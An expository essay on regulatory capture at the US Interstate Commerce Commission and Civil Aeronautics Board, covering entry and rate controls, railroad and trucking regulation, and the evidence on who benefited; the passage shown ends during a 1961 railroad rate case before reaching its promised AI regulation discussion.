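# Regulatory capture at the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, their abolition, and what the record predicts for a frontier AI regulator

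## How the two agencies controlled prices and entry, and what capture means

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) were United States federal agencies that decided which firms could carry goods and passengers between states, and at what prices. The ICC regulated mainly railroads and, later, trucks, and existed from 1887 to 1995. The CAB regulated airlines from 1938 to the end of 1984. Economists came to treat both as leading cases of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees, and Congress abolished them. Their history is relevant to whether governments should set up a dedicated regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

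Congress created the ICC to regulate railroads. According to the National Archives' page on the *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, many places had only one railroad, and railroads gave large shippers rebates that farmers shipped too little to get. The new law required "reasonable and just" charges, made railroads publish their rates and stick to them, and banned pooling, in which competing lines shared traffic or earnings. It did not let the Commission decide who could build or run a railroad. Congress later extended the agency's authority to buses and trucks in 1935, water carriers in 1940 and freight forwarders in 1942, according to Bernard Diederich, a former CAB lawyer writing in The Federal Lawyer (2015). By the mid-1970s the ICC oversaw some 18,000 firms, more than 17,000 of them motor carriers.

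The CAB began as the Civil Aeronautics Authority, which the U.S. Congress set up in the *1938 Civil Aeronautics Act*. It took its later name and form on 30 June 1940, according to the National Archives' guide to the *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*. Congress copied the design from the ICC. Each agency started with five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The first terms were staggered, and later ones lasted six years. No more than three members could come from one party. Members could not own shares in the industry, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lawyers call this kind of agency an independent commission, and Congress used the same model for the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

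### One applicant and one route

Suppose that in 1950 a small firm with sound aircraft and competent crews wants to fly passengers between Cleveland and Nashville, a route another airline already serves.

Entry control is the power to decide which firms may serve a market. Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, an airline needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" to carry passengers between states. It applied in writing to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which posted a notice of the application. Anyone with an interest in the matter could then file a protest, including an airline already flying the route, and a public hearing followed. The Board had to refuse the application unless it found that the airline was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that the public convenience and necessity required it.

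Congress never defined the second test, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission points out. It gave the Board a list of aims to consider, including competition "to the extent necessary" for the sound development of air transport. The Board could therefore reject a competent applicant because it thought the existing service was enough.

The airline already on the route probably never faced that test. Congress grandfathered firms that were flying when the controls began, giving them certificates more or less automatically. An airline only had to apply within 120 days and prove that it had operated continuously from 14 May 1938 until the law took effect. The Board then had to certify it for the routes it had flown, unless its service had been "inadequate and inefficient".

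If the newcomer still wins a certificate, it names the two cities and any stops between them. The firm is now a common carrier, a transport firm that must serve all customers on published terms. It must carry people on reasonable request, it may not unduly favour one customer or town over another, and it cannot drop the route unless the Board finds that the public interest allows it. The firm can still add flights or buy better aircraft as it likes, because the Act bars the Board from writing limits on schedules or equipment into a certificate.

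The firm had no such freedom over fares. The Board had rate control, which is the power to approve, set or forbid prices, including minimum prices. The firm had to file its fares with the Board and charge exactly those, with no refunds or side deals, and it normally had to give thirty days' notice of any change. If it later filed a cheaper fare, a rival could complain, and the Board could suspend the new fare for up to 180 days while it held a hearing. After the hearing, the Board could set the exact fare, a maximum or a minimum. It had to weigh the public's need for transport at the lowest cost consistent with adequate service, and also each airline's need for enough revenue to provide that service under efficient management. These two requirements conflict whenever one airline can fly a route more cheaply than another.

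### How the controls can produce a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to keep their prices above the level competition would produce. Cartels tend to collapse because members secretly offer discounts and the high price attracts outsiders who charge less.

A regulator that controls both rates and entry can give competing firms a cartel enforced by the state. This is more reliable than a private cartel because secret discounts become an offence. A price floor alone is not enough, because new firms enter and split the traffic until nobody earns extra profit. Closing entry alone still lets the existing firms undercut one another.

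The 1938 Act also let airlines file agreements with each other about fares, or about sharing traffic and earnings, and required the Board to approve any that it did not find unlawful or adverse to the public interest. Approval exempted the parties from antitrust law as far as the agreement required. Congress had taken the opposite approach to railroads in 1887, when it made each day of a pooling agreement a separate offence. The 1938 Act's presumption in favour of agreements among established airlines did not extend to newcomers, which were refused entry unless the Board found a need for their service.

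These powers made a cartel possible but not inevitable. A board with the same powers could have admitted every competent applicant and used its control of fares only to set ceilings. The historical question is how the board's members used their powers.

Firms can gain rent from such controls, meaning income above what is needed to keep capital or labour in its present use. In an invented example for the Cleveland route, flying one passenger costs $40, including ordinary wages and an ordinary return on the aircraft. The Board keeps the fare at $50, and 100,000 people fly each year. The rent is $10 per passenger, or $1 million a year. Another 20,000 people would have flown at $40, and their loss from not flying does not become income for anyone else.

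Shareholders may not keep all the rent. If a union wins pay that adds $6 to the cost of each passenger, beyond what was needed to keep the crews in their jobs, then workers receive $600,000 of the $1 million rent and owners receive $400,000. Competition can also use up the rent. Because airlines could add flights freely, they might compete for passengers at the fixed $50 fare by flying more often with emptier cabins, until each passenger cost $50 to carry. Travellers would pay as much as before, but nobody would earn any rent. Fares can therefore be unfairly high even when airlines' profits are modest.

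### What counts as capture

The older explanation of agencies like these is public-interest theory, the view that regulation exists to correct market failures such as monopoly or harm to third parties. It fits the founding of the ICC well enough, since railroads with no competitors were overcharging their customers. It can also explain entry control. Diederich describes how overcapacity, bankruptcies and safety problems in trucking led many states to limit entry before Congress acted.

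The rival explanation is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms cause a regulator to consistently serve their interests at the public's expense. The best-known version is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their essay on *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, object that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict without showing that they do. A rule can help both an industry and the public, at least compared with having no rule.

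People use the word capture loosely, and three other things often pass for it.

Bribery is a crime in which an official sells a decision, whereas capture can happen entirely within the law. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses influence through campaign contributions, threats of political or legal retaliation, the hope of a later job in the industry, and familiarity, which can leave officials thinking about problems the way the firms do. A single bribe also doesn't amount to capture, because a member who takes money over one route has not made the whole agency serve the airlines.

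A regulator can also benefit an industry through honest error. If the Board had set the $50 fare because its staff overestimated the cost of fuel, the airlines would have gained without having captured the Board. Daniel Carpenter makes the related point in ProMarket that a set of rules can be inefficient without being captured.

The third is harder to separate, because sometimes the statute itself orders protection. Congress told the Board to consider each airline's need for revenue, so a member who voted for a higher fare on that ground was following instructions. Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes as one measure of the public interest, and by that measure the member was not captured. But the industry may have shaped the statute. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers regulation "in law or application", so it includes capture of the statute as well as capture of the agency.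 Testing for the first means examining who pressed Congress for the law and what they got, while testing for the second means examining how the agency's members used the discretion Congress left them.

Carpenter and Moss set out what anyone alleging capture ought to show. Applied to the Cleveland route, their standard looks like this:

1. A public interest that the policy defeated. The critic has to say what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong. "The lowest fare that covers the cost of safe service" would do.
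2. A policy that moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Here the critic would show that the Board turned away capable applicants and that fares stayed well above cost.
3. Action by the industry, taken with that aim, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most claims of capture have trouble meeting the third requirement. The established airline's protest against the newcomer proves that the airline wanted the application to fail and acted on that, but not that the protest decided the case. The Act invited such protests, and a board that read "necessity" strictly might have refused the application even if nobody had objected. Better evidence would come from comparing contested applications with uncontested ones, or from papers in which board members explained their decisions.

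Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard may miss some real capture. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are much more common at present. That seems reasonable for a historian, but less obviously so for someone designing a new agency, who has to guard against capture before anyone can prove it. They write that the CAB's control of entry probably comes closer than any other American case to meeting all three requirements, but even there they call proof of the industry's causal role "elusive".

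They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it outright. Showing that an agency is biased towards its industry is therefore not enough to justify abolishing it.

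### Economic and safety regulation

Everything so far concerns economic regulation, which controls prices, entry and service. Safety regulation deals with whether an operation is likely to hurt anyone. The 1938 Act contained both, in separate titles, and the Cleveland firm had to satisfy both.

Under the safety title, federal officials set minimum standards for the design and construction of aircraft, licensed pilots and mechanics, and inspected equipment. An airline also needed its own safety certificate, which the Act confusingly calls an "air carrier operating certificate". The agency had to issue one if the applicant had proper equipment and could operate safely, even if another airline already flew the route or would lose money to the newcomer. Every qualified applicant would therefore get a safety certificate, whereas under the economic title only one of them, or none, might be approved.

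Firms also want different things from a regulator under the two kinds of regulation. Established carriers gain when an agency strictly enforces limits on entry. Safety rules mostly cost them money, so they are usually tempted to get those rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think most of the recent alarm about capture has concerned it. An agency can be too strict with newcomers when it controls entry and too lenient with incumbents when it regulates safety.

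Safety regulation can also restrict entry, because an expensive standard can keep small firms out just as a certificate does. The economist W. Kip Viscusi made that argument in 1992 about federal limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and Viscusi thought this was presumably because the cost of compliance now held back newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, or broad public support for the limits, would also explain why the firms stopped asking. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is the main way a pure safety regulator could end up keeping firms out, as the CAB did with certificates.

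Both agencies did some safety work as well as economic regulation. The ICC gained authority over rail safety in 1893 and over truck drivers' qualifications and hours in 1935. The CAB investigated air accidents until Congress moved that job to the National Transportation Safety Board under a 1966 law. Safety work could therefore be separated from economic regulation, and when Congress later removed the controls on fares and routes, it did not have to give up aircraft inspection.

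## Railroads and the ICC, 1887–1934

A railroad in the 1880s had to pay for its track, its bridges and the interest on its bonds whether or not a train ran. Carrying one more carload added little to its expenses, so a railroad with rivals on a route had reason to accept almost any rate above the cost of fuel and handling. If every rival did the same, rates could fall below what any of them needed to cover its debts.

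The railroads' usual remedy was to agree on rates, but most of these agreements failed. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) write in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* that nearly all markets between major terminals, such as Chicago and New York, had open cartels that only partly worked, and that rates there swung often and widely. A smaller town along the way often had only one railroad, which charged at or near the monopoly price. A farmer could pay more to send grain part of the way to New York than a Chicago merchant paid to send it the whole way.

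This pricing made commercial sense because through traffic would not cover the cost of the track, so other traffic had to. The historian Albro Martin thought it also benefited the public. In his account, as described in Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), low through rates let producers compete in distant markets. Many consumers each gained a little, while producers who lost the advantage of being nearby complained loudly that railroads should charge by the mile.

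### Who gained from each clause of the 1887 Act

Shippers who depended on a single railroad stood to gain the most from the Act's requirement that charges be "reasonable and just." But the Act did not define a reasonable rate, and it left unclear whether the Commission could set a new rate in place of one it had condemned.

The ban on discrimination and the duty to publish rates helped small shippers, who had not been getting rebates. Both rules could also help railroads, because secret rebates undermined rate agreements.

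The long-haul/short-haul rule barred a railroad from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction, under "substantially similar" conditions. Short-haul shippers gained, but merchants in the big terminals stood to lose because a railroad could comply by raising the long-haul rate instead of cutting the short-haul one.

The effect on railroads is less obvious. Suppose a hypothetical line carries 100 carloads a week from Chicago and 100 from a town further east. Before the Act, cutting the Chicago rate by $2 a carload to win business would cost the railroad $200 a week on freight it already carries. Once the rule has pushed both rates to the same level, the railroad would have to cut the town's rate too, for a total cost of $400. Each railroad therefore has less reason to start a price war, even without collusion. In the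 model that Gilligan and colleagues built on this idea, short-haul prices always fall, and long-haul prices rise unless the railroads compete perfectly on the long routes. Total profits can rise or fall.

The ban on pooling hurt the railroads and helped long-haul shippers, who had benefited whenever a cartel broke down.

### The dispute over who wanted the law

In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that railroads sought federal regulation, contrary to historians' long-held view that farmers and other shippers demanded it and railroads fought it. He called railroads "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" (quoted in Harbeson 1967). Kolko thought they wanted the federal government to stabilise rates and profits, which their own agreements could not do, and to protect them from harsher state regulators. Some testimony supports this view. Albert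 Fink, a railroad man who organised rate agreements, wrote in 1876 that voluntary cooperation might not be enough and that "governmental supervision and authority may be required", according to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*.

Kolko accepted that railroads had not deliberately started the movement and that no law could have passed without shippers' support, but he argued that shippers were divided, so railroads could always recruit some of them. That makes his thesis hard to test, because shipper support for a bill then counts as evidence of railroad influence. The statute also banned pooling, which would be odd in a law written to rescue cartels. Some three decades later, the historian Maury Klein judged Kolko's version of capture "pretty thoroughly demolished", as quoted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog.

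Economists have found more support for the idea that railroads benefited. Paul MacAvoy's *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965) examined the eastern railroad cartels from 1870 to 1900, mainly through the grain trade from Chicago to New York. Priest (2016), in *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900*, credits MacAvoy with working out how to detect and measure cheating on the cartel's price. MacAvoy found that long-haul rates were higher and steadier after the Act, which suggests that the Act helped the cartels hold. Later critics questioned the statistics and pointed out that strong demand for rail transport could have raised rates and kept private agreements together without the Commission's help.

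Share prices offer a way round that problem because they reflect how investors expect a law to affect profits. Researchers look at how prices moved when news about the law came out, after accounting for movements in the rest of the market. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act significantly raised railroad share prices, and took this as support for the revisionist side.

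Gilligan and colleagues applied the method to monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five regional groups of railroads and one group of coal-mining companies, which stood in for short-haul shippers. They examined returns around the Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling of October 1886, which barred states from regulating interstate rail rates and so made a federal law more likely, and around April and May 1887, when the new Commission began to interpret the long-haul/short-haul rule. Over the two periods combined, coal companies gained 15.8 percent, southern railroads 13.1 percent and the railroads of the main eastern cartel 11.0 percent. The other three groups gained between 2.3 and 4.6 percent.

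The gains from the Act were larger for railroads that earned high returns, which the study used as a sign of monopoly over local traffic. Railroads whose cartels kept failing did not gain the most, as they should have if the Act had worked by propping up cartels. These results fit the model of the long-haul/short-haul rule better than Kolko's account.

The *Wabash* result is hard to interpret because the ruling freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, which investors might have welcomed whatever Congress did next. The rise in coal shares is harder to explain this way, although that estimate was imprecise. The second result did not hold in the version that Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast published in 1990, where the Commission's early rulings took away some of the railroads' gains.

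Votes in Congress give further evidence of who pushed for the law. The House favoured a bill by John Reagan of Texas that was tougher on railroads than the Senate's preferred bill, by Shelby Cullom of Illinois. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, analysed every House roll call on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. They estimated each member's political position from his whole voting record, then tested whether it predicted his railroad votes better than economic facts about his area, such as railroad capital and the value of farmland, did.

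The House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104 in July 1886. A member's general political position correctly predicted 92 percent of those votes, compared with 81 percent for the economic variables and 56 percent for guessing that every member voted with the majority. Members from the former Confederate states voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill, while almost all New England members opposed it. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that southerners saw regulation partly as a way to take money back from the northern investors who increasingly controlled southern railroads.

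On the final vote in January 1887, members from states with more railroad capital and higher railroad returns were less likely to support the compromise bill. Strong railroad support for the bill would probably have produced the opposite pattern. The study can't rule out earlier influence, and Poole and Rosenthal accept that there must have been hard bargaining over the bill's economic terms before anyone voted. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), by Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, puts more weight on that bargaining, arguing that who benefits from a regulatory law depends on which interests control the relevant committees and on the need to satisfy two chambers.

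The evidence supports a narrower claim than Kolko's. Shippers and southern politicians drove the law, and railroads shaped parts of it. Investors expected many railroads to do well under it, but that does not show that the railroads asked for it.

### The courts weaken the Commission

President Cleveland named the first commissioners on 22 March 1887. On 23 April they suspended the long-haul/short-haul rule for the transcontinental railroads, though they rejected some other petitions with what The Railway Age called a "severe admonition". The petitions suggest that many railroads did not think the rule helped them, although a railroad could profit from a rule that bound its competitors and still want an exemption for itself.

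In *Kentucky & I. Bridge Co. v. Louisville & N. R. Co.* (1889), a federal circuit court held that the Commission had only administrative powers, not judicial ones. It could order a railroad to stop a practice, but it needed a court to enforce the order.

By 1892 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was considering pressing for the Commission's abolition. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became Attorney General in 1893, advised against it. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would probably grow more sympathetic to railroads as it aged. He concluded that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it."

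The letter, which writers on capture often quote, shows that a well-connected railroad lawyer saw how an agency could be useful to the firms it regulated. Because it was advice about the future, it is not evidence that the commissioners were already doing what railroads wanted, and judging by his question, Perkins did not think they were.

In 1897 the Supreme Court took away most of the Commission's remaining power. The Commission had claimed that its power to condemn a rate as unreasonable also let it set the maximum rate that would replace it. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *President Roosevelt's Railroad Policy* (1905) explains that the Court rejected this claim in the *Maximum Rate* cases, holding that the Commission could judge only whether a rate had been reasonable in the past. Later that year, in the *Alabama Midland* case, the Court let railroads cite competition at the distant city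 as a reason for charging more on the shorter haul. Competition was the usual cause of such differences, so the ruling left little of the long-and-short-haul rule in force.

Olney had valued the Commission because it was weak. But Prager found that railroad shares fell when courts cut its powers in the 1890s, so investors seem to have thought a stronger Commission was better for the railroads. Olney may have been thinking of protection from hostile politicians, while investors were thinking of protection from price wars.

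### Congress restores the Commission's powers

Congress rebuilt the agency in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates. This supports Kolko's argument, because rebates cost railroads money and they wanted the practice stopped. Harbeson replies that earnings rose once rebates ended, but nobody had shown that published rates rose significantly or that profits became unreasonable.

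The Hepburn Act of 1906 restored the Commission's power to set maximum future rates, which it had lost in 1897. According to The Federal Lawyer, the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 then let the Commission suspend a new rate on its own initiative while it investigated whether the rate was lawful. A railroad might therefore have to wait for permission to raise its rates.

In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Martin argued against Kolko that Congress had frozen railroad rates just as general prices began to rise after thirty years without inflation. Earnings fell, and a rebuilding programme that had started in 1897 stopped. Reason recounts that Edward Harriman, who controlled the Union Pacific, foresaw the Hepburn Act and urged his fellow directors to cut planned improvements and pay the money out as dividends before the government could take it, which suggests he did not expect the regulator to protect his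 interests.

The best-known test came in 1910, when the eastern railroads asked for a 10 percent increase in freight rates. Louis Brandeis, then a lawyer for the shippers, agreed that the railroads needed more money but said they could save $1 million a day through "scientific management", a system for making factory work more efficient. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*, which summarises a 1997 article by Phillip Longman, calls the figure utterly unfounded. The Commission refused the increase and did not expressly approve a widespread rise until the Five Per Cent case of 1914. By the middle of the decade many large railroads were in desperate financial trouble, and after the United States entered the First World War the government took over the rail system.

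Martin probably blames the Commission for too much. Longman dates the start of the steep fall in real rates to 1897, and the average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile dropped by nearly 24 percent even as costs soared. During the first nine of those years, the Commission had no power to set future rates, so inflation and the railroads' own pricing must explain that part of the decline. A financial panic in 1907 also hurt railroad shares and investment. Martin has much better evidence from after 1910, when the Commission refused the railroads' requests for higher rates.

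### The Transportation Act of 1920

When Congress returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, it changed the Commission's purpose. The main concern, according to the economist Thomas Gale Moore in Econlib, was to make railroads profitable. The Transportation Act required the Commission to set rates that would give them a "fair rate of return". It also gave the Commission power over minimum rates, mergers and new securities, and required railroads to get its approval before building or closing a line.

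Before the 1920 Act, the Commission could not set minimum rates or keep out new lines, so it could not have run the railroads as a cartel. Moore says the Act "essentially cartelized" the industry.

If the railroads were a cartel, they were not a very profitable one. Moore notes that even in the prosperous 1920s, railroad earnings never reached the level the Act implied was fair. Congress had also required railroads that earned more than 6 percent to hand over half the excess, and it did not repeal that clause until 1933. Trucking companies, which the Commission did not yet regulate, were taking freight from the railroads by charging less. During the Depression the railroad industry as a whole lost money, and its leaders joined the Commission in asking Congress to regulate trucking as well.

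### Whether railroads had captured the Commission

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard is the public interest. A reasonable measure of it here is whether rates protected shippers served by only one railroad while still paying for the system's upkeep.

The evidence does not support the claim that railroads captured the Commission before 1906. Short-haul rates fell after the 1887 Act, as short-haul shippers had wanted, and the courts did more than the commissioners to disable the agency. The railroads were partly responsible for its weakness because they fought it in court, but winning there did not give them control of the Commission.

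Between 1906 and 1917 the Commission moved away from the railroads' interests. If Martin and Longman are right, it gave in to shippers and farmers at the expense of the railroads and eventually the public, which needed the track. That would be a serious regulatory failure, but a different kind from capture.

The 1920 Act comes closer to capture. It protected railroads from price-cutting and from new lines, and a few years earlier the railroads had asked a joint committee of Congress for regulation of minimum rates. But the rail system had just come close to breaking down, and even a legislator with no sympathy for railroad owners could have concluded that they needed more revenue. It is therefore hard to prove that Congress sacrificed the public interest in 1920. The claim is much easier to prove for the later extension of the same controls to trucking, an industry of many small firms with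 no track to pay for.

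## Trucks and railroads under the ICC, 1935–1975

In the early 1930s an unemployed man could go into trucking with a down payment on a used truck, and many did. Railroad rates made the business attractive because the railroads charged much more to move a ton of manufactured goods than a ton of grain or coal, a practice called value-of-service pricing. A trucker could match the higher rate and offer faster, door-to-door delivery. According to Congress's auditing agency, GAO (1978), this competition left the railroads with mostly low-value bulk freight.

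### Who asked for the Motor Carrier Act

States began regulating trucks and buses in the 1910s. Thomas Gale Moore's *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* attributes these laws mainly to pressure and lawsuits from railroads. Stigler looked for the same influence in state limits on truck weights. In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate trucking, except for highway safety and maintenance. The railroads then campaigned for a federal law, but 37 bills failed over the next decade.

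State regulators also wanted Congress to fill the gap. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *The Motor Carrier Act of 1935* (1965) gathers the recollections of people who worked on the law or under it. One of them, the ICC economist Charles Morgan, traced its text to a bill that the state commissioners' association had worked out with committees of railroad executives and truckers. Joseph Eastman, an ICC commissioner who was also Federal Coordinator of Transportation, modelled his own bill on that one, and his became the Act. In 1932 the ICC had recommended regulating trucks, partly to equalise competition with the railroads, although it could not say how much of the railroads' trouble came from trucks and how much from the Depression.

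Truckers disagreed about federal regulation. John Keeshin, who ran a large Chicago firm, toured the country arguing for it and listed the general counsel of the Illinois Central Railroad among his allies. The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body, preferred to regulate itself under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal scheme that let industries write their own codes of competition. At its October 1934 meeting, according to the minutes, one manager opposed federal regulation "unless rate relief cannot be obtained otherwise". After the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in May 1935, the association backed Eastman's bill.

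The law's defenders said competition had become destructive. Clinton Reynolds, who managed truck and bus companies in the Pacific Northwest, recalled that inexperienced operators went broke because they did not know their own costs, and others immediately took their places. After truckers met to agree on rates, some raced to the telephone to be the first to break the agreement. Walter McFarland, a railroad lawyer, remembered small truckers changing their prices by the hour, which no carrier with published rates could match. The ICC also found drivers working long hours in unsafe trucks.

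These defenders were looking back from 1965, and several had prospered under the Act. Their memories also conflict. Morgan counted the railroads among the law's "ardent proponents", while Reynolds remembered them obstructing it. The history of the draft supports Morgan. The hardship the defenders described was real, but that doesn't settle whether it called for limits on entry.

Breen (1982), in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry*, argues that price wars cause lasting losses only when fixed costs are a large share of the total, firms cannot recover what they have invested, and demand is in long-term decline. Otherwise some firms leave and prices recover. Railroads came close to meeting these conditions, but truckers did not, because they could sell a truck or move it to another route. The argument that price wars would cause lasting losses in trucking was most plausible in the Depression,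 when a failed trucker had no other job to go to, and much weaker once freight traffic was booming after the war. Unsafe driving justified safety rules, which the Act also provided, but those rules did not require a limit on the number of firms.

Eastman expected the law to make trucking firms larger, partly by "discouraging the smaller scale operations". Representative James Wadsworth objected that it would restrict competition. According to Reynolds, nobody else in the House stood up to support Wadsworth's motion to postpone the bill.

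### How a trucker got a certificate

The Act grandfathered common carriers that had been operating on 1 June 1935. According to Nelson (1965), in *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport*, the Commission made each applicant prove that every part of its business was genuine and had continued without a break until the Commission decided the case. Most decisions came in 1941 or later, so a trucker who had carried furniture in 1935 but stopped in 1938 for lack of business could lose the right to carry it.

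Truckers filed about 89,000 of these applications. Moore reports that the Commission granted fewer than a third and put considerable limits on those it granted. These figures probably overstate how many firms it shut out, since Nelson puts the number of existing carriers at about 40,000. In 1942 the Supreme Court told the Commission not to break up a carrier's business product by product, but Nelson found little change afterwards.

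New firms, and existing ones that wanted to expand, faced a harder test, which the Commission set out in a 1936 bus case. They had to show that their service would meet a public need, that existing carriers could not meet it as well, and that the new service would not harm those carriers in a way contrary to the public interest. The Commission usually wanted proof that existing carriers' facilities were physically inadequate. It also ruled early on that an offer of lower rates did not count, though that was the most obvious reason a shipper might want a new carrier.

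Established carriers could protest applications, and they had to prove less than the applicants did. GAO found that some tried to block every applicant with form letters that did not address the shipper's needs. Even a successful application could be expensive for the rights it gained. The Bee Line Express Company of Birmingham, Alabama, spent about $1,500 to get limited permission to serve Albertville, a town of 5,037 people, but the Commission refused to let it serve Boaz, which had 3,078.

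The Commission granted 46.8 percent of applications in samples of cases from 1947 and 1953, and its chairman said in 1975 that more than 500 new carriers entered the industry each year. But many grants were as narrow as Bee Line's, and the figures leave out truckers who never applied because they expected to lose.

### One product, one road, one direction

A certificate named the goods a trucker could carry, the places it could serve and often the road it could use. A federal survey of certificates and permits in 1942, which Nelson summarises, found that 62 percent of regulated truckers could carry only particular commodities. Of these, excluding truckers with specialised equipment, about 40 percent could carry only one commodity or class of commodity. About a third of intercity truckers had limits on what they could carry on return trips, and almost 10 percent had to return empty.

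Some restrictions forced long detours. When a trucker acquired rights to a new territory, it usually had to route freight through a point common to the old and new rights. Benson (2002), in *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency*, describes a firm that could haul from Cincinnati to Indianapolis and from Indianapolis to Louisville, but not directly from Cincinnati to Louisville, so the trip was 217 miles instead of 101. Pacific Eastern Refrigerated Lines told the Commission that it had to send trucks from midwestern cities to the West Coast through Rapid City, South Dakota, which added 35 to 470 miles to each trip.

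The restrictions' effect on the industry as a whole is less clear. Benson cites a study covering 1940 to 1963 that found 43 to 52 percent of regulated trucks running empty. That is hard to reconcile with a survey of New England carriers, which reported that 17.2 percent of their miles in 1954 were empty. In another sample, common carriers ran full in both directions far more often than truckers who carried only exempt farm goods. The large common carriers had broad certificates and little competition for return loads, whereas exempt truckers were mostly limited to farm goods on the way back. The restrictions therefore probably reduced empty running for some carriers by increasing it for others.

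### Rate bureaus

Truckers had to file their rates with the Commission and normally wait thirty days before changing them. At first this pushed rates down, because every carrier could see what the others charged. One trucker near Philadelphia who had never carried cigars looked up the rate that the cigar carriers had filed and filed a much lower one. A trade association official told this story in 1965 as an example of chaos, although the lower rate would have saved cigar makers money on shipping.

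The Commission responded by ordering minimum rates. Truckers formed rate bureaus, which set prices jointly, and more than twenty-five existed within a few months of the Act. A member could still propose its own rate, but the bureau told the other members before filing it. As Breen explains, competitors could then match a price cut before it took effect, so the firm that made it would gain few customers.

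Joint pricing of this kind could violate the antitrust laws. In 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto, exempting rate bureaus whose agreements the Commission approved. The exemption guaranteed each carrier's right to act alone, but competitors could still protest a lower rate to the Commission. Carriers protested 227 rate cuts in 1946 and 4,712 in 1962. By then the Commission was suspending almost half of the protested rates. In a sample of its 1955 decisions, it disapproved 70.9 percent of the cuts it had suspended.

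The number of regulated trucking firms fell from about 26,000 in 1939 to 17,571 in 1963, although regulated intercity traffic had grown fivefold by 1959. A 1959 study by John Meyer and colleagues, cited by Nelson, found small and large trucking firms "on a cost parity", which suggests that larger firms had no cost advantage that would have let them displace smaller ones in an open market.

The trucking cartel covered only part of the market. Manufacturers could avoid regulated rates by buying their own trucks, and farm goods were exempt. By 1975 unregulated trucks carried 56 percent of intercity road freight, measured in ton-miles.

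### What happened when poultry left the system

Farmers had persuaded Congress to exempt the hauling of agricultural products from entry and rate controls. The House replaced "unprocessed" in the exemption with a phrase that excluded only "manufactured products", which left the courts to decide what counted as manufactured. In the 1950s they ruled that fresh and frozen dressed poultry and frozen fruits and vegetables were still agricultural products. Truckers could therefore carry them without a certificate and set their own rates.

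The Department of Agriculture compared what truckers charged before and after. In 1956–57, rates for fresh poultry were about 33 percent below their 1952 level, and rates for frozen poultry were 36 percent below their 1955 level. Rates for frozen fruits and vegetables fell by 11 to 29 percent between 1955 and 1957, with an average drop of 19 percent. Shippers also reported better service.

In a comparison over time, the effect of some other change can look like the effect of deregulation. GAO lists several criticisms of the department's work: it did not show that truckers actually charged the quoted rates, it did not allow for market changes, including a slump in poultry, and it contained arithmetic errors.

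In August 1958 Congress put frozen fruits and vegetables back under regulation, and a follow-up study found that most of the rates that changed went up. A poultry slump cannot explain why vegetable rates fell when controls ended and rose when they returned, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, though its size is not. Nelson adds that part of the gap may have come from lower pay for drivers of exempt trucks, which would be a loss to the drivers as well as a saving for shippers.

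Applying these percentages to all freight is riskier, because chickens and frozen peas may not be typical. Moore did so in 1972 and estimated that regulating surface freight cost between $3.2 billion and $8.9 billion a year in 1968 dollars. The ICC's economists replied in 1976 that regulation produced net benefits of up to $4.4 billion. The Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that monitored inflation, said the ICC's economists had used Moore's method but changed the assumptions. They assumed, for example, that rates would be higher without regulation, which is the opposite of what the poultry evidence suggests.

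### Holding up railroad rates

The ICC also stopped railroads from cutting their rates. It had been able to set minimum rail rates since 1920, and in 1940 Congress told it to preserve the "inherent advantages" of each form of transport. In 1958 Congress told it not to keep one carrier's rates high to protect another form of transport, but required it to consider the national transportation policy, which included the 1940 instruction.

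The Southern Railway tested the new wording in 1961. It had bought aluminium hopper cars, nicknamed Big John, that each held about 100 tons of grain, and it proposed to cut rates by roughly 60 percent for customers who filled several cars at once. Much of the grain then moved by truck or barge. Because of the exemptions for farm goods and bulk cargo, those competitors could generally change their prices without permission, while the railroad needed the Commission's approval.

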